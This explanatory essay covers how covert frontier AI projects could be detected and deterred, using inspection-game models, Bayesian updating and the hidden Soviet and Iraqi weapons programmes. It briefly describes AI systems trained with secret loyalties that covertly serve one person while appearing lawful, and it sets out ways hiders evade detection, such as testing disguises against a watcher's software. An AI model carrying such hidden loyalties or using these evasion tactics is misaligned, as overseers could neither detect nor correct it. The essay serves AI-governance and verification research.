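# Detecting covert advanced AI development, and deterring it by making secrecy costly

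## What covert AI development is and what traces it leaves

Covert AI development is work on advanced artificial intelligence that its builders hide. Much of the writing about it comes from people who want governments to limit or halt the most advanced AI work by treaty, because such a treaty is worth little if a signatory can carry on in secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft text that would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, potentially for decades. Its drafters do not expect governments to adopt it soon. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario offered as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The problem exists even without a treaty, because AI companies already work with models that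 the public has not seen, and outsiders have to guess how good those models are.

A covert project is AI development whose builders deliberately hide its existence, scale or level of capability from those who would restrict it or respond to it. The hider is the party that conceals the project, and the watcher is the party that tries to find it, such as an intelligence agency, a treaty inspectorate, a regulator or a rival firm. Ordinary commercial confidentiality, such as keeping training code secret, does not make a project covert. But a company that understates its best model's capabilities to keep regulators away is running a covert project, even if the company is publicly known.

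### Who hides, and from whom

A state that breaks an agreement it has signed probably has the best means of hiding. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) imagines a government project like a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, with excellent security and secret data centres. Inspectors may not even suspect that such a project exists. One commenter in the online discussion of *AI 2040* wrote that the American and Chinese governments could probably build covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than any outsider.

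An AI company's existence and line of business are public, but it can conceal how capable its newest internal model has become. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* estimates that the public usually hears of a new capability roughly three to nine months after it exists, though this figure is the writer's guess and not based on measurement. The same post predicts that if a company built artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do most of what human minds do), only its leadership, its security staff and a few walled-off teams would know for some months.

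*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that companies might plausibly prefer secrecy if automating AI research produced extremely powerful systems within a few months. The essay also sets out the common objections. Training a powerful model might require contact with many customers, who would then see what it can do. Foreign intelligence services would probably find out anyway. The risk of a leak also grows with the size of the development and the number of people who know about it.

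The remaining kind of hider is a small group or an AI system that acts inside someone else's organisation without the owner's knowledge. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve the law and the public while covertly advancing one person's aims, and would be hard to detect. Engineers who trained such a loyalty into their employer's model would be hiding from the employer as well as from the government. Scher's list of likely violators doesn't include such insiders, but it does include rogue academics and poorly funded researchers, who would make progress slowly or through a wholly new approach, if at all. Insiders and these researchers would look rather alike to a watcher, since neither group needs a facility large enough to photograph.

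### Existence, size and capability

A watcher may want to know whether a project exists, how large it is, or how capable its AI is. Good evidence on one of these questions can be nearly useless for another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, warns of the "large leap" from locating a data centre to working out what its owners do with it. It adds that a watcher who examined only the AI products on public sale would miss everything a company keeps internal.

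The main unknown depends on who is hiding the project. With a state, it is whether a project exists at all. A company's project is known to exist and its size is partly known, so the dispute is about how capable its AI is. With insiders, the main unknown is again whether a project exists, but within a data centre whose location is public.

A project's size is also a poor guide to what it might discover. Size is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip designed for AI data centres. According to work by Barnett that Scher cites, about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than eight H100e to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

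The hider also faces a difficulty. Scher reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so researchers have to run much larger tests to learn which ones are worth keeping, and larger tests are easier to notice. It is not publicly known how tightly computing power limits frontier research. If the limit is loose, a watcher who counts chips could miss the most important project.

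### The five traces

A project can give itself away through its chips, its electricity and buildings, its people, its outputs, or its money.

| Trace | What it reveals | Which hider leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Missing or undeclared chips put a rough ceiling on how large a project could be. | Mainly a state, which has to buy, divert or manufacture them; insiders borrow their owner's. |
| Electricity and buildings | A large power supply and a suitable building show where heavy computing could take place. | Mainly a state with a new site; a company can use sites that everyone knows. |
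| People | Someone who has worked on a project can reveal that it exists and what it is for. | States and companies, and any human group of insiders; an AI system acting alone may leave almost nothing. |
| Outputs | Products, discoveries or attacks hint at how capable the AI is. | Any hider who puts the AI to use outside its own walls. |
| Money | Spending or income without a good explanation suggests undeclared work. | States and companies on the spending side; any hider who profits on the income side. |

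Chips are the most promising physical trace because so few factories can make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Even so, Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Observers can therefore be nearly certain that many chips have been smuggled, but they have only a rough idea of how many, let alone who is using them.

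Buildings are easier to see but harder to interpret. Satellites can photograph a data centre in visible and infrared light, and planning documents sometimes reveal one too. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* relays a Bloomberg report that local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved data centres designed around chips whose export to China the United States restricts. One state-owned site in Yiwu County was to hold about 70 percent of the capacity. These plans, which were not hidden, show where someone intends to put chips, but not whether the chips will arrive or what they will compute. Electricity use is even harder to interpret because, as Baker and colleagues point out, power has many uses besides AI. The power draw of a known data centre may help distinguish training a model from its everyday use, but it is too coarse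 a measure to show which kind of training is under way.

The people who work on a covert project may well be the trace that a state finds hardest to suppress. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical reports on three AI models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The companies defined "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out the workers who built and maintain the data centres, many of whom could also leak information. The wartime atomic bomb project is a precedent. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts how spies, most of them motivated by ideology, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Counterintelligence officers were at a disadvantage because the project needed scarce talent and could not be selective in hiring.

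Scher therefore rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the methods most likely to expose a covert project. But this trace may fade. A developer hiding a project can confine the secret to a small, well-vetted team, and once AI systems can do AI research, a project may need computing power but hardly any researchers. Baker and colleagues are slightly less pessimistic, because somebody still has to lead the organisation and look after the data centre.

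Outputs are the most direct evidence of capability, but they are hard to attribute. A watcher who saw a surprising scientific or military advance would have to decide whether it came from ordinary work, permitted AI or forbidden AI, and Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could do so quickly. The hider can also delay the evidence by using the model only in its own work (internal deployment). Independent testers might notice that a model has improved more than its declared inputs explain, but they need access to the model, which an entirely secret project will not give them.

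Covert AI development can leave traces in both spending and income. Intelligence agencies can look for payments for chip rentals or new staff, and auditors can check whether an organisation's cash flows add up. Some discrepancies are obvious without accounting expertise. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. Some people also expect the first owner of a very advanced AI to use it to trade on financial markets, in which case the profits might be a clue.

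### How much a trace should change the watcher's mind

All of these traces can have innocent explanations. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should shift an opinion. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of one in five means odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are what one believed before seeing the evidence, and they should start from the base rate, which is how common the thing is in general. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The posterior odds are what one ought to believe after seeing the evidence.

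Suppose a dog barks in the night and its owner wonders whether there is a burglar. Burglars come to this house on one night in a thousand, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. The dog barks on nine out of ten nights when there is a burglar and, because of foxes, on one in ten when there is none. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 9 to 999, or 1 to 111, which is a probability just under one percent. A burglary is still unlikely, even though the dog is a decent alarm.

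Suppose the owner also finds a window forced open, which is 200 times more likely on a night with a burglar than on a night without one. If foxes and forced windows are unrelated, the likelihood ratios multiply, and the odds rise to 200 to 111, or about 64 percent. The ratios would not multiply this way if the two clues had a common innocent cause. The dog would also be little use against a burglar who brings it meat. If the meat cuts the chance of barking from nine in ten to one in ten, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, and the owner learns nothing from either barking or silence.

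Updating the odds that a covert AI project exists is simple arithmetic, but choosing the starting odds is hard because nobody has a list of past covert projects, found and unfound, from which to calculate a base rate. Suppose two analysts agree that a new report is 20 times more likely if a secret project exists. If one starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that it exists and the other with 1 to 10, they finish at 1 to 50 and 2 to 1, so they disagree about whether to act even though both read the report correctly.

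### What secrecy costs

A developer may also give up a secret project because hiding it costs too much, even if nobody would ever have found it. The secrecy tax is any cost or lost gain that falls on a project because it is hidden. It need not be imposed by law, and usually nobody collects the money.

Some of the secrecy tax is imposed by design. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code of AI training on large, known clusters and look for undeclared methods. A covert team that had found a better algorithm on its own small cluster could not then use it on those larger machines without revealing it to the inspectors, so it would be limited to the chips it had hidden. The team would lose most of the value of its discovery even if the inspectors did not know the team existed. A prison sentence for forbidden research is not part of the secrecy tax, because it would apply to open and secret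 violators alike.

A developer hiding its work also chooses to accept some disadvantages to avoid notice. Baker and colleagues observe that a data centre underground, or in a building disguised as something else, would probably cost more and involve more accomplices than an ordinary one. A company that keeps its best model internal gives up the revenue from selling it. Secrecy may also gradually make an organisation worse at its work. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* discusses the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that people shielded from outside scrutiny begin to bend decisions towards their own budgets and status. If Kantrowitz was right, these habits carry over and harm a state's later secret projects too.

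It would be a mistake to count every such cost as a gain for the watcher. A hider who pays to build underground is buying a lower chance of discovery, and may be getting good value. A government that expects a decisive military advantage might put up with almost any expense, while a firm that is after profit has a budget. How far outsiders can rely on detection, and how far on making secrecy expensive, therefore depends on whether three claims hold:

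- The watcher faces an opponent who adapts, a situation that game theorists study as the inspection game.
- Making covert profit harder weakens the motive to build in secret.
- Unusual returns, meaning profits well above what the risk taken and the earner's known methods would lead one to expect, are weak evidence of hidden AI.

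## Why detection is a game against an opponent who adapts

In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) used the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of reasoning about a thinking opponent as if it were part of nature. He recalls that Crusoe began to fortify his house after finding a footprint in the sand. In one of Tsebelis's two examples, a person without an umbrella is deciding whether to go out and can treat the chance of rain as fixed, because the weather does not depend on who goes outdoors. In the other, a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the police that way, because they respond to how many people speed.

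### Searching for someone who knows the search method

A search method that finds eight out of ten test shipwrecks will probably find about eight in ten other wrecks in similar water, because wrecks don't adapt to the search. Test results are a less reliable guide when the target can adapt. Suppose analysts test a way of spotting data centres in satellite pictures, and it finds 80 out of 100 known sites whose owners were not trying to hide them. Someone hiding a project who learns how the method works can study the 20 sites it missed and build something like them, so the probability of detecting a covert project could be far below 80 percent. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes inspection in general as a statistical test that becomes a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data to conceal what it is doing.

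A published detection threshold is especially easy to design around. If a treaty required owners to register every site with more than 1,000 AI chips, and inspectors could reliably find sites of that size, a hider with 10,000 chips would build eleven sites with about 900 chips each. The inspectors would then find nothing, even though their tools worked as well as they did in tests. The hider would need eleven buildings and more staff, and chips at separate sites can't exchange data as quickly as chips in one hall. The threshold would therefore still impose a secrecy tax on the project, even though it no longer helped anyone find it. If the inspectors also checked a few small sites at random, no site size would be entirely safe for the hider.

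The probability of detection also depends on the hider's skill, which advanced AI might improve. A hider could use AI to plan purchases that look ordinary, or to test disguises against a copy of the watcher's image-recognition software until one works. The watcher can use AI too, and nobody knows which side would gain more. But a covert project that goes well would eventually give the hider better AI than the watcher has, so the project might become harder to find as it advances.

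### A model of the hider and the watcher

In an inspection game, one player chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses whether to inspect, each anticipating the other's choice. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, traces the model to Melvin Dresher, who proposed it in a 1962 RAND memorandum to study violations of arms-control treaties. A simple version shows when a hider would give up.

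The hider either complies, which pays 0, or runs a covert project. If the watcher misses the project, the hider gains b. If the watcher finds it, the hider loses c. The watcher inspects with probability q, and an inspection finds a project that exists with probability d, which is the detection probability. The chance that the watcher both inspects and finds the project is therefore qd, and the hider's average payoff from violating is:

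(1 − qd)b − qdc

The hider is indifferent between violating and complying when this equals 0, which happens when:

qd = b/(b + c)

If qd is any higher, the hider does better to comply. Suppose that b is 10 and c is 20. Then the hider complies if its chance of being found is more than 10/30, or one third. If an inspection has a 0.8 chance of finding the hidden work, the watcher has to inspect about 42 percent of the time, since 0.42 × 0.8 is about one third.

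If better disguise halves the detection probability to 0.4, the watcher has to inspect 83 percent of the time. If it falls to 0.2, even constant inspection won't deter the hider, because deterrence requires at least a one-third chance of detection. The hider would still expect to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4, from the project.

A hider can also buy a disguise to make detection less likely. Suppose the watcher inspects half the time with a detection probability of 0.8, so the chance of finding a project is 0.4 and a violation would lose the hider 2 on average. If the hider spends 2 on a disguise that cuts the detection probability to 0.4, the chance of discovery falls to 0.2 and the average payoff rises to 4, or 2 after paying for the disguise. The hider would be deterred only if the disguise cost more than 4. To judge whether it can deter a hider, a watcher should therefore use the detection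 probability that remains after the hider has bought the best disguise available.

Deterrence also depends on how quickly the hider can finish. *Timely inspection and deterrence* considers inspections with a critical time, which is the longest the watcher can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to achieve its purpose. Suppose the watcher has a 10 percent chance each month of finding a project. Over six months its chance is 47 percent, which is above the one third needed to deter the hider. Over three months it is only 27 percent. If better tools let the hider finish the same work in three months rather than six, the watcher would lose its deterrent even if it searched as well as before.

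### How a secrecy tax changes the calculation

If the secrecy tax removes a fraction t of an undetected project's gain, that gain falls from b to (1 − t)b. A tax of one half cuts the gain from 10 to 5, and the chance of discovery needed to deter the hider falls from one third to 5/25, or one fifth. If each inspection has a detection probability of 0.8, the watcher now has to inspect only 25 percent of the time.

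With poor detection the tax does something more important. A watcher who inspects constantly finds the project with probability d, so the hider's average payoff is (1 − d)(1 − t)b − dc. For this to be no more than 0, the tax has to satisfy:

t ≥ 1 − dc/((1 − d)b)

When d is 0.2, dc is 4 and (1 − d)b is 8, so the hider gives up if the tax takes at least half of its gain. Here is the same calculation for other detection probabilities, still with b at 10 and c at 20:

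| Detection probability | Inspection rate needed without a tax | Tax needed under constant inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 42% | none |
| 0.5 | 67% | none |
| 0.3 | no rate is high enough | 14% |
| 0.2 | no rate is high enough | 50% |
| 0.1 | no rate is high enough | 78% |
| 0.05 | no rate is high enough | 89% |

The secrecy tax matters most where detection is weak, because the watcher's ability to deter the hider at all can depend on it. Where detection is strong, the tax only saves some inspections. But the tax needed for deterrence approaches 100 percent as the probability of detection approaches zero, and it is hard to think of a rule that would take away 90 percent of the value of a military breakthrough. So the tax can make up for poor detection, but probably not for a complete lack of it.

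In this example, doubling the penalty to 40 would work just as well as halving the gain. But penalties are limited. A court can't take more from a company than the company owns, and other countries may not dare to punish a nuclear power at all. A secrecy tax doesn't depend on anyone catching the hider, so it may still work where the threat of a heavier penalty isn't credible.

The tax in the formula falls only on projects that succeed. Some costs of secrecy come earlier, such as the extra expense of building underground, and the hider pays them even if the watcher later finds the site. With a detection probability of 0.2, an upfront cost of 4, only 40 percent of the gain, is enough to deter the hider. This assumes that the money doesn't also improve concealment. If it does, the watcher has to redo the calculation with a lower detection probability, as in the disguise example.

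### Tsebelis's objection

All of this assumes that the inspector sets an inspection rate and never changes it. Tsebelis objects that inspectors have costs too and will adjust to what they expect the other side to do. If the police are always out, drivers stop speeding. The police then have no reason to stay, so they leave, drivers speed again, and the police come back.

No pair of fixed choices is stable in such a game. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides act at random with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing. Let e be the cost of inspecting and h the harm that the watcher prevents by finding a project. If the hider violates with probability p, an inspection prevents pdh of harm on average. The watcher is indifferent about inspecting when this equals the cost, so in equilibrium:

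p = e/(dh)

If an inspection costs 1, the harm is 10 and the detection probability is 0.8, the hider violates 12.5 percent of the time.

The hider's gain, its penalty and the secrecy tax do not appear in this formula. If a tax halves the gain, the watcher inspects 25 percent of the time instead of 42, and the hider still violates 12.5 percent of the time. Tsebelis concludes that heavier fines reduce policing and leave the crime rate unchanged. He says the same of welfare policies that make an honest life more attractive, and he extends the argument to regulated industries, economic sanctions and managers who supervise their staff. If he is right, a secrecy tax would reduce the inspectors' work but leave covert projects as common as before.

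The mathematics does not depend on perfectly rational players. Tsebelis gets the same equilibrium when each side is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs, and also when both simply switch to whatever has been working better. His empirical support is weaker. He cites Daniel Nagin's 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which found that the research could not rigorously confirm that penalties deter crime. But researchers with poor crime data would have had the same difficulty even if penalties did deter crime, so the review is little help in deciding whether Tsebelis is right.

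Tsebelis's argument also applies only where constant inspection would deter the hider. He accepts this in his discussion of sanctions, where a country always misbehaves if the penalty is smaller than its gain from misbehaving. In the example with a detection probability of 0.2 and no tax, the hider always violates. A tax just above 50 percent makes the mixed equilibrium possible, and the violation rate drops to 1/(0.2 × 10), or 50 percent. Raising the tax further does not lower the rate. A secrecy tax therefore still matters where detection is poor, which is where the watcher needs it most, though his objection is serious where detection is good.

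A tax reduces how often each suspect needs inspecting, so the same team can cover more suspects. Suppose the watcher has one team, and each suspect needs inspecting 42 percent of the time. The team can cover two suspects but not three. With a tax of one half, each suspect needs inspecting only 25 percent of the time, so the team can cover four.

Tsebelis also grants that tougher penalties reduce violations in the short run, before the police respond by enforcing less. A treaty on AI might only have to hold for a decade or so, and the short run could cover much of that. But relying on this would be risky, because a government can cut an inspectorate's budget in any year.

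To make violations less frequent, Tsebelis recommends changing the watcher's incentives. In the formula, the chance of a violation, p, falls when inspections become cheaper or more accurate, or when the watcher cares more about the harm. A watcher who put the harm from a covert superintelligence project at 1,000 instead of 10 would keep inspecting until p fell to 1 in 800. Raising the value placed on harm only works if the watcher believes the harm is that great, and governments disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is.

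### When the watcher commits first

In Tsebelis's game, the inspector relaxes as soon as the other side follows the rules. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, studied what happens if the inspector can announce its inspection probabilities in advance. The other side can't openly threaten to break the rules, because it has already promised to obey them.

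*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) shows that the watcher then inspects exactly as often as in the mixed equilibrium, but the hider complies. The hider gains nothing by violating at the announced rate, and if it violated anyway, the watcher could announce a very slightly higher rate at which it would lose by violating. In the running example, the watcher announces a 42 percent inspection rate, and the violation rate falls from 12.5 percent to zero. The watcher's average loss, counting both inspections and harm, falls from 1.25 to 0.42, while the hider's average payoff stays at 0.

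Tsebelis argued that the order of moves makes no difference, because a police force that inspected more than the equilibrium rate would see crime stop and would then want to cut back. But a watcher who has committed to an inspection rate cannot cut back. Von Stengel and Tsebelis agree on how often the watcher inspects but not on how often the hider violates. Whose account better fits covert AI projects depends on whether a real inspectorate could keep inspecting a country that had behaved well for years.

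A secrecy tax makes the watcher's promise to inspect easier to believe, because it lowers the inspection rate the watcher has to promise and so makes the promise less burdensome to keep. If the detection probability is below one third, no promised rate would be enough without a tax, however firmly the watcher was committed.

Von Stengel describes a watcher who commits to inspecting with a set probability, using a roulette wheel or any other random device whose odds the hider can check. The hider knows how likely an inspection is each month, but not whether one has been drawn for this month. The watcher can therefore publish how often it inspects without revealing when it will come or what instruments it will bring. This suits a treaty inspectorate with a list of registered sites, but it suits an intelligence agency much less well, because the hider can't see secret searches and so can't tell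 whether the agency is keeping its promise. An unregistered data centre also isn't on any list, so the watcher has to search a whole country for it, probably with a much lower chance of success.

The inspector also has to make the right kind of promise. In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections, and the hider can count them. The hider obeys the rules while any inspections remain, then breaks them in every later period until it has committed all the violations it wants. Suppose a treaty allows one surprise inspection a year, the hider wants one month of forbidden work, and the penalty is twice the gain. Von Stengel's solution implies that the inspector should come with a probability of 1 in 14 in each of the first eleven months and 3 in 14 in December. The hider waits for the visit and then does its forbidden work safely. It loses its chance only if the visit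 comes in December, so it succeeds with a probability of 11 in 14, or 79 percent. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix the overall frequency of inspections and use a public random draw to decide when they happen. An inspection in March would then not make April any safer for the hider.

That example assumes an inspector can catch only what is happening during the visit. An inspector of data centres has somewhat better prospects, because a hall full of undeclared chips would still be there the following month. But a finished training run may leave much less to find, especially if the hider has wiped and moved the chips.

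How much inspection is needed to deter a violation depends on what happens after one is detected. Ferguson and Melolidakis imagine a firm with twenty truckloads of toxic waste and twenty days to get rid of them. Each day it can dump one truckload in the river or pay half a unit for legal disposal. If the inspector catches it dumping, it loses one unit and carries on the next day. The inspector can watch on only one of the days, yet its best plan is to inspect on the first day with a probability of one half, because each truckload is a separate gamble and a smaller chance would leave dumping attractive. In von Stengel's game, a detected violation ends the hider's opportunities. With the same stakes and the same twenty days, a 1 in 21 chance of inspection on the first day is enough to make the hider wait, since it would be risking everything it could gain later. An inspectorate with few inspections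 can therefore deter much more if it can shut a project down for good than if the owner can pay a fine and start again.

Von Stengel shows that the inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the hider has already got away with, which is encouraging because inspectors rarely know what they have missed. But this holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the hider would have gained from it. In a covert AI project, the last step could be worth far more than all the earlier ones, and nobody could raise the penalty to match.

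### What the model leaves out

The simple model assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms. The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms, and that in practice the great majority of inspected parties obey the rules. When so few parties cheat, even a modest rate of false alarms can make most alarms false. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 sites, 10 of which hide a project. An inspection detects a real project with probability 0.8 and raises a false alarm at an innocent site with probability 0.1. The inspectors get 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, so only about one alarm in thirteen is true. A government could hardly impose a severe penalty on that evidence, and a hider who knows this will expect a smaller one.

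If the watcher punished every alarm anyway, innocent parties would suffer too, so the payoff from complying would no longer be 0. To make the hider in the running example give up, the watcher would then have to inspect 45 percent of the time instead of 42. The watcher could demand stronger evidence before accusing anyone, but then it would miss more real projects. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, conclude that announced inspections can still lead the inspected party to obey the rules despite possible false alarms, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

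The model also has only one hider. Von Stengel mentions that his work could be extended to several inspected parties, which would be important for AI because rivals may suspect each other. A government that complies while its rival cheats could fall dangerously behind. If it puts that loss at 5, it will cheat unless its own chance of being found is at least one half, compared with one third when it trusted the rival. Even a false rumour of a rival's secret project could therefore undermine deterrence.

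A hider who expects a decisive advantage is even harder to deter. The Soviet Union and Iraq both ran secret weapons programmes in breach of their treaties, and some people expect superintelligence to offer far more than any weapon has. If the gain is 1,000 and the penalty stays at 20, the watcher needs a 98 percent chance of finding the project to deter the hider. With a detection probability of 0.8 and constant inspection, the secrecy tax would have to take 92 percent of the gain. A tax that large is conceivable for gains the hider must collect in public, such as trading profits, which disclosure rules might reduce, but it is much less plausible for a surprise attack.

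The penalty may shrink as well. A government that expects to become too powerful to punish will treat c as zero. The formula then gives b/b, or 1, so only a certainty of detection would deter it. The same is true of people who don't care about the penalty, perhaps because they believe their project will save the world or their country won't survive without it. The watcher can't rely on deterrence against hiders like these, and has to either find the project early enough to stop it or keep them from getting the chips they need.

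## Hidden weapons programmes in the Soviet Union and Iraq

The Soviet Union and Iraq both joined treaties banning weapons that they were secretly developing, and much of what they hid has since become public. The two cases show how outside observers can miss a programme with tens of thousands of staff, and how they can believe a programme still exists after it has ended.

### A programme with 65,000 staff

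The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons, but has no inspectors. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), members share information voluntarily and deal with suspicions by consulting each other. AMC Insights (2026), an Uppsala University publication, scores treaties on the strength of their verification. It gives the convention 18.82 and its highest score, 58.69, to START I, an American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

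The Soviet Union was among the first members. Its leaders had approved a new biological weapons programme by secret decree in 1971, and in 1973 they created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine industry, to carry it out. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) puts the whole programme at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff, of whom roughly 30,000 belonged to Biopreparat. Many of Biopreparat's plants did make medicines and veterinary products. One building at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan held ten fermenters, each four storeys high, and could produce 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months, but none of this was evident from outside.

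Western intelligence agencies had plenty of clues about the Soviet germ-weapons programme. American analysts had photographs of the main open-air test site, Vozrozhdeniye Island, from 1957. But a 1965 report did not call it a germ-weapons site, partly because its test grids did not look like American ones and people lived on another island three miles away. In April 1979 about 100 grams of dried anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk after somebody failed to replace a ventilation filter, and dozens of people downwind died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. By March 1980 American intelligence had accounts from four Soviet informants, one of them a physician, that contradicted this story.

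By the mid-1980s American agencies correctly said that the Soviet Union was genetically engineering germs for war, but not everyone believed them. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control, complained that the estimates "went beyond the evidence too many times". British and American officials also assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones. Their prior odds of a Soviet biological programme were so low that even good evidence hardly changed their minds.

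In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He was the director of a Leningrad institute in Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons organisation founded 16 years earlier, and he described a programme about ten times larger than Western agencies had suspected.

The Soviet leadership responded by offering tours. Staff hid the evidence they could move and memorised cover stories, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, ordered weapons work to resume once the visitors had left. British and American experts visited seven sites in 1991, 1993 and 1994. They still saw chambers for testing aerosols and explosions, and safety equipment far beyond what the declared research needed. They concluded that their hosts were misrepresenting the work on plague. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had admitted in January 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. Smithson thinks that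 Britain and the United States then put too little pressure on Russia to make sure the programme closed, and in a 2020 report the American government repeated concerns that it had never fully closed.

The number of people who know a secret is probably a worse guide to whether it will leak than what those people risk by talking, although people often argue that a big secret project is bound to leak. If the Soviet programme employed, on average, half of its 65,000 staff over the 16 years before a senior defector got out, they worked about 520,000 person-years in that time. At that rate, a project with 1,000 people lasting five years would have about a one percent chance of a senior member defecting. But one defector is a poor basis for a rate, and the Soviet Union was a police state where KGB officers spied on the scientists. The wartime atomic bomb project, which had no such regime, leaked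 much faster.

The programme also limited what most of its staff could reveal. Scientists went through four levels of clearance, and at the second level their superiors told them the work was purely defensive. Few knew everything that went on in their own institute. A junior researcher who defected could have described some odd experiments and unusual security next door, but probably not a national programme.

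These precautions hindered research, since scientists couldn't discuss their work with the laboratory next door. But this hindrance was small compared with what the Soviet leaders expected to gain. Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, said that biological weapons cost a tiny fraction of what other weapons did.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq before 1991

Iraq's nuclear programme did face inspectors. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that in about 50 years no country has tried to divert a significant amount of material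 from a site under these checks.

Countries that wanted a nuclear bomb hid their work from inspectors. Iraq did secret work in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited, and at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, it built a uranium enrichment plant designed for 90 electromagnetic separators. The IAEA missed the programme, which came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991. Baker judges that Iraq had nearly succeeded in making a weapon. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret nuclear facilities while under the standard agreement. As an inspection game would predict, the high chance of being caught at a declared site led these governments to work elsewhere rather than stop.

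The negotiators of the standard agreement knew that it would not find secret facilities. Baker collects several explanations of why they accepted this. They expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them. They also believed that most countries couldn't build every stage of nuclear production in secret, which Iraq proved wrong. Finally, they believed that governments would never allow inspectors to roam and that the IAEA had no good way to search anyway. In Baker's view, these last two beliefs were true at the time but did not stay true for long.

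After Iraq's hidden weapons programme came to light, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text dates from 1997. A government that adopts it must also report its uranium mines, its centrifuge factories, its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the other buildings on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these with 24 hours' notice and can ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country. They wipe surfaces with a cloth, which a laboratory checks for particles of uranium or plutonium. If a government can't allow access to a place, it must make every reasonable effort to meet the inspectors' needs at a nearby location.

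Even with the Additional Protocol, the IAEA cannot search a whole country. It still learns of suspicious places mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, and Baker thinks it could not replace them. Its inspectors can check those tips in a way that other governments will believe. In Iran they took samples at three suspected sites, and at all three they found man-made uranium particles that the Iranian government struggled to explain.

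Baker knew of no country that had built or run a secret plant for making nuclear material while under the protocol. That is encouraging, but the record is short and can include only violations that somebody found. The IAEA is also slow to conclude that a country has no undeclared nuclear activity. For 2021, it was still evaluating this for 60 of the 132 countries that had both agreements.

### Looking for weapons that Iraq no longer had

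Iraq had a biological weapons programme too, with about 500 staff. The bombing campaign of 1991 left an unusually clear record of how well outsiders could locate it, because analysts had to choose targets. They looked for visible signs such as multiple fences, guard towers, air defences and heavy air-handling equipment. Smithson compares their judgements with what inspectors later established:

| Site | What analysts believed before the war | What inspectors established |
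|---|---|---|
| Salman Pak, Al Taji | Biological weapons sites | Basically correct |
| Al Muthanna | A chemical weapons site | It also developed, tested and filled biological weapons |
| Al Hakam | Not a dedicated biological weapons plant | Iraq had built it to make biological weapons |
| Al Daura | A civilian vaccine plant | It also made botulinum toxin |
| Al Kindi, Al Latifayah | Biological weapons plants | They did not make biological weapons |

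The bombers also destroyed a baby-milk factory unconnected to the programme and missed the places where Iraq had hidden its filled warheads. Al Daura had little visible security, so it is easy to see why it was missed. The failure to target Al Hakam is more worrying, because it stood alone in the desert under heavy guard and had much the same layout as Iraq's main chemical weapons plant.

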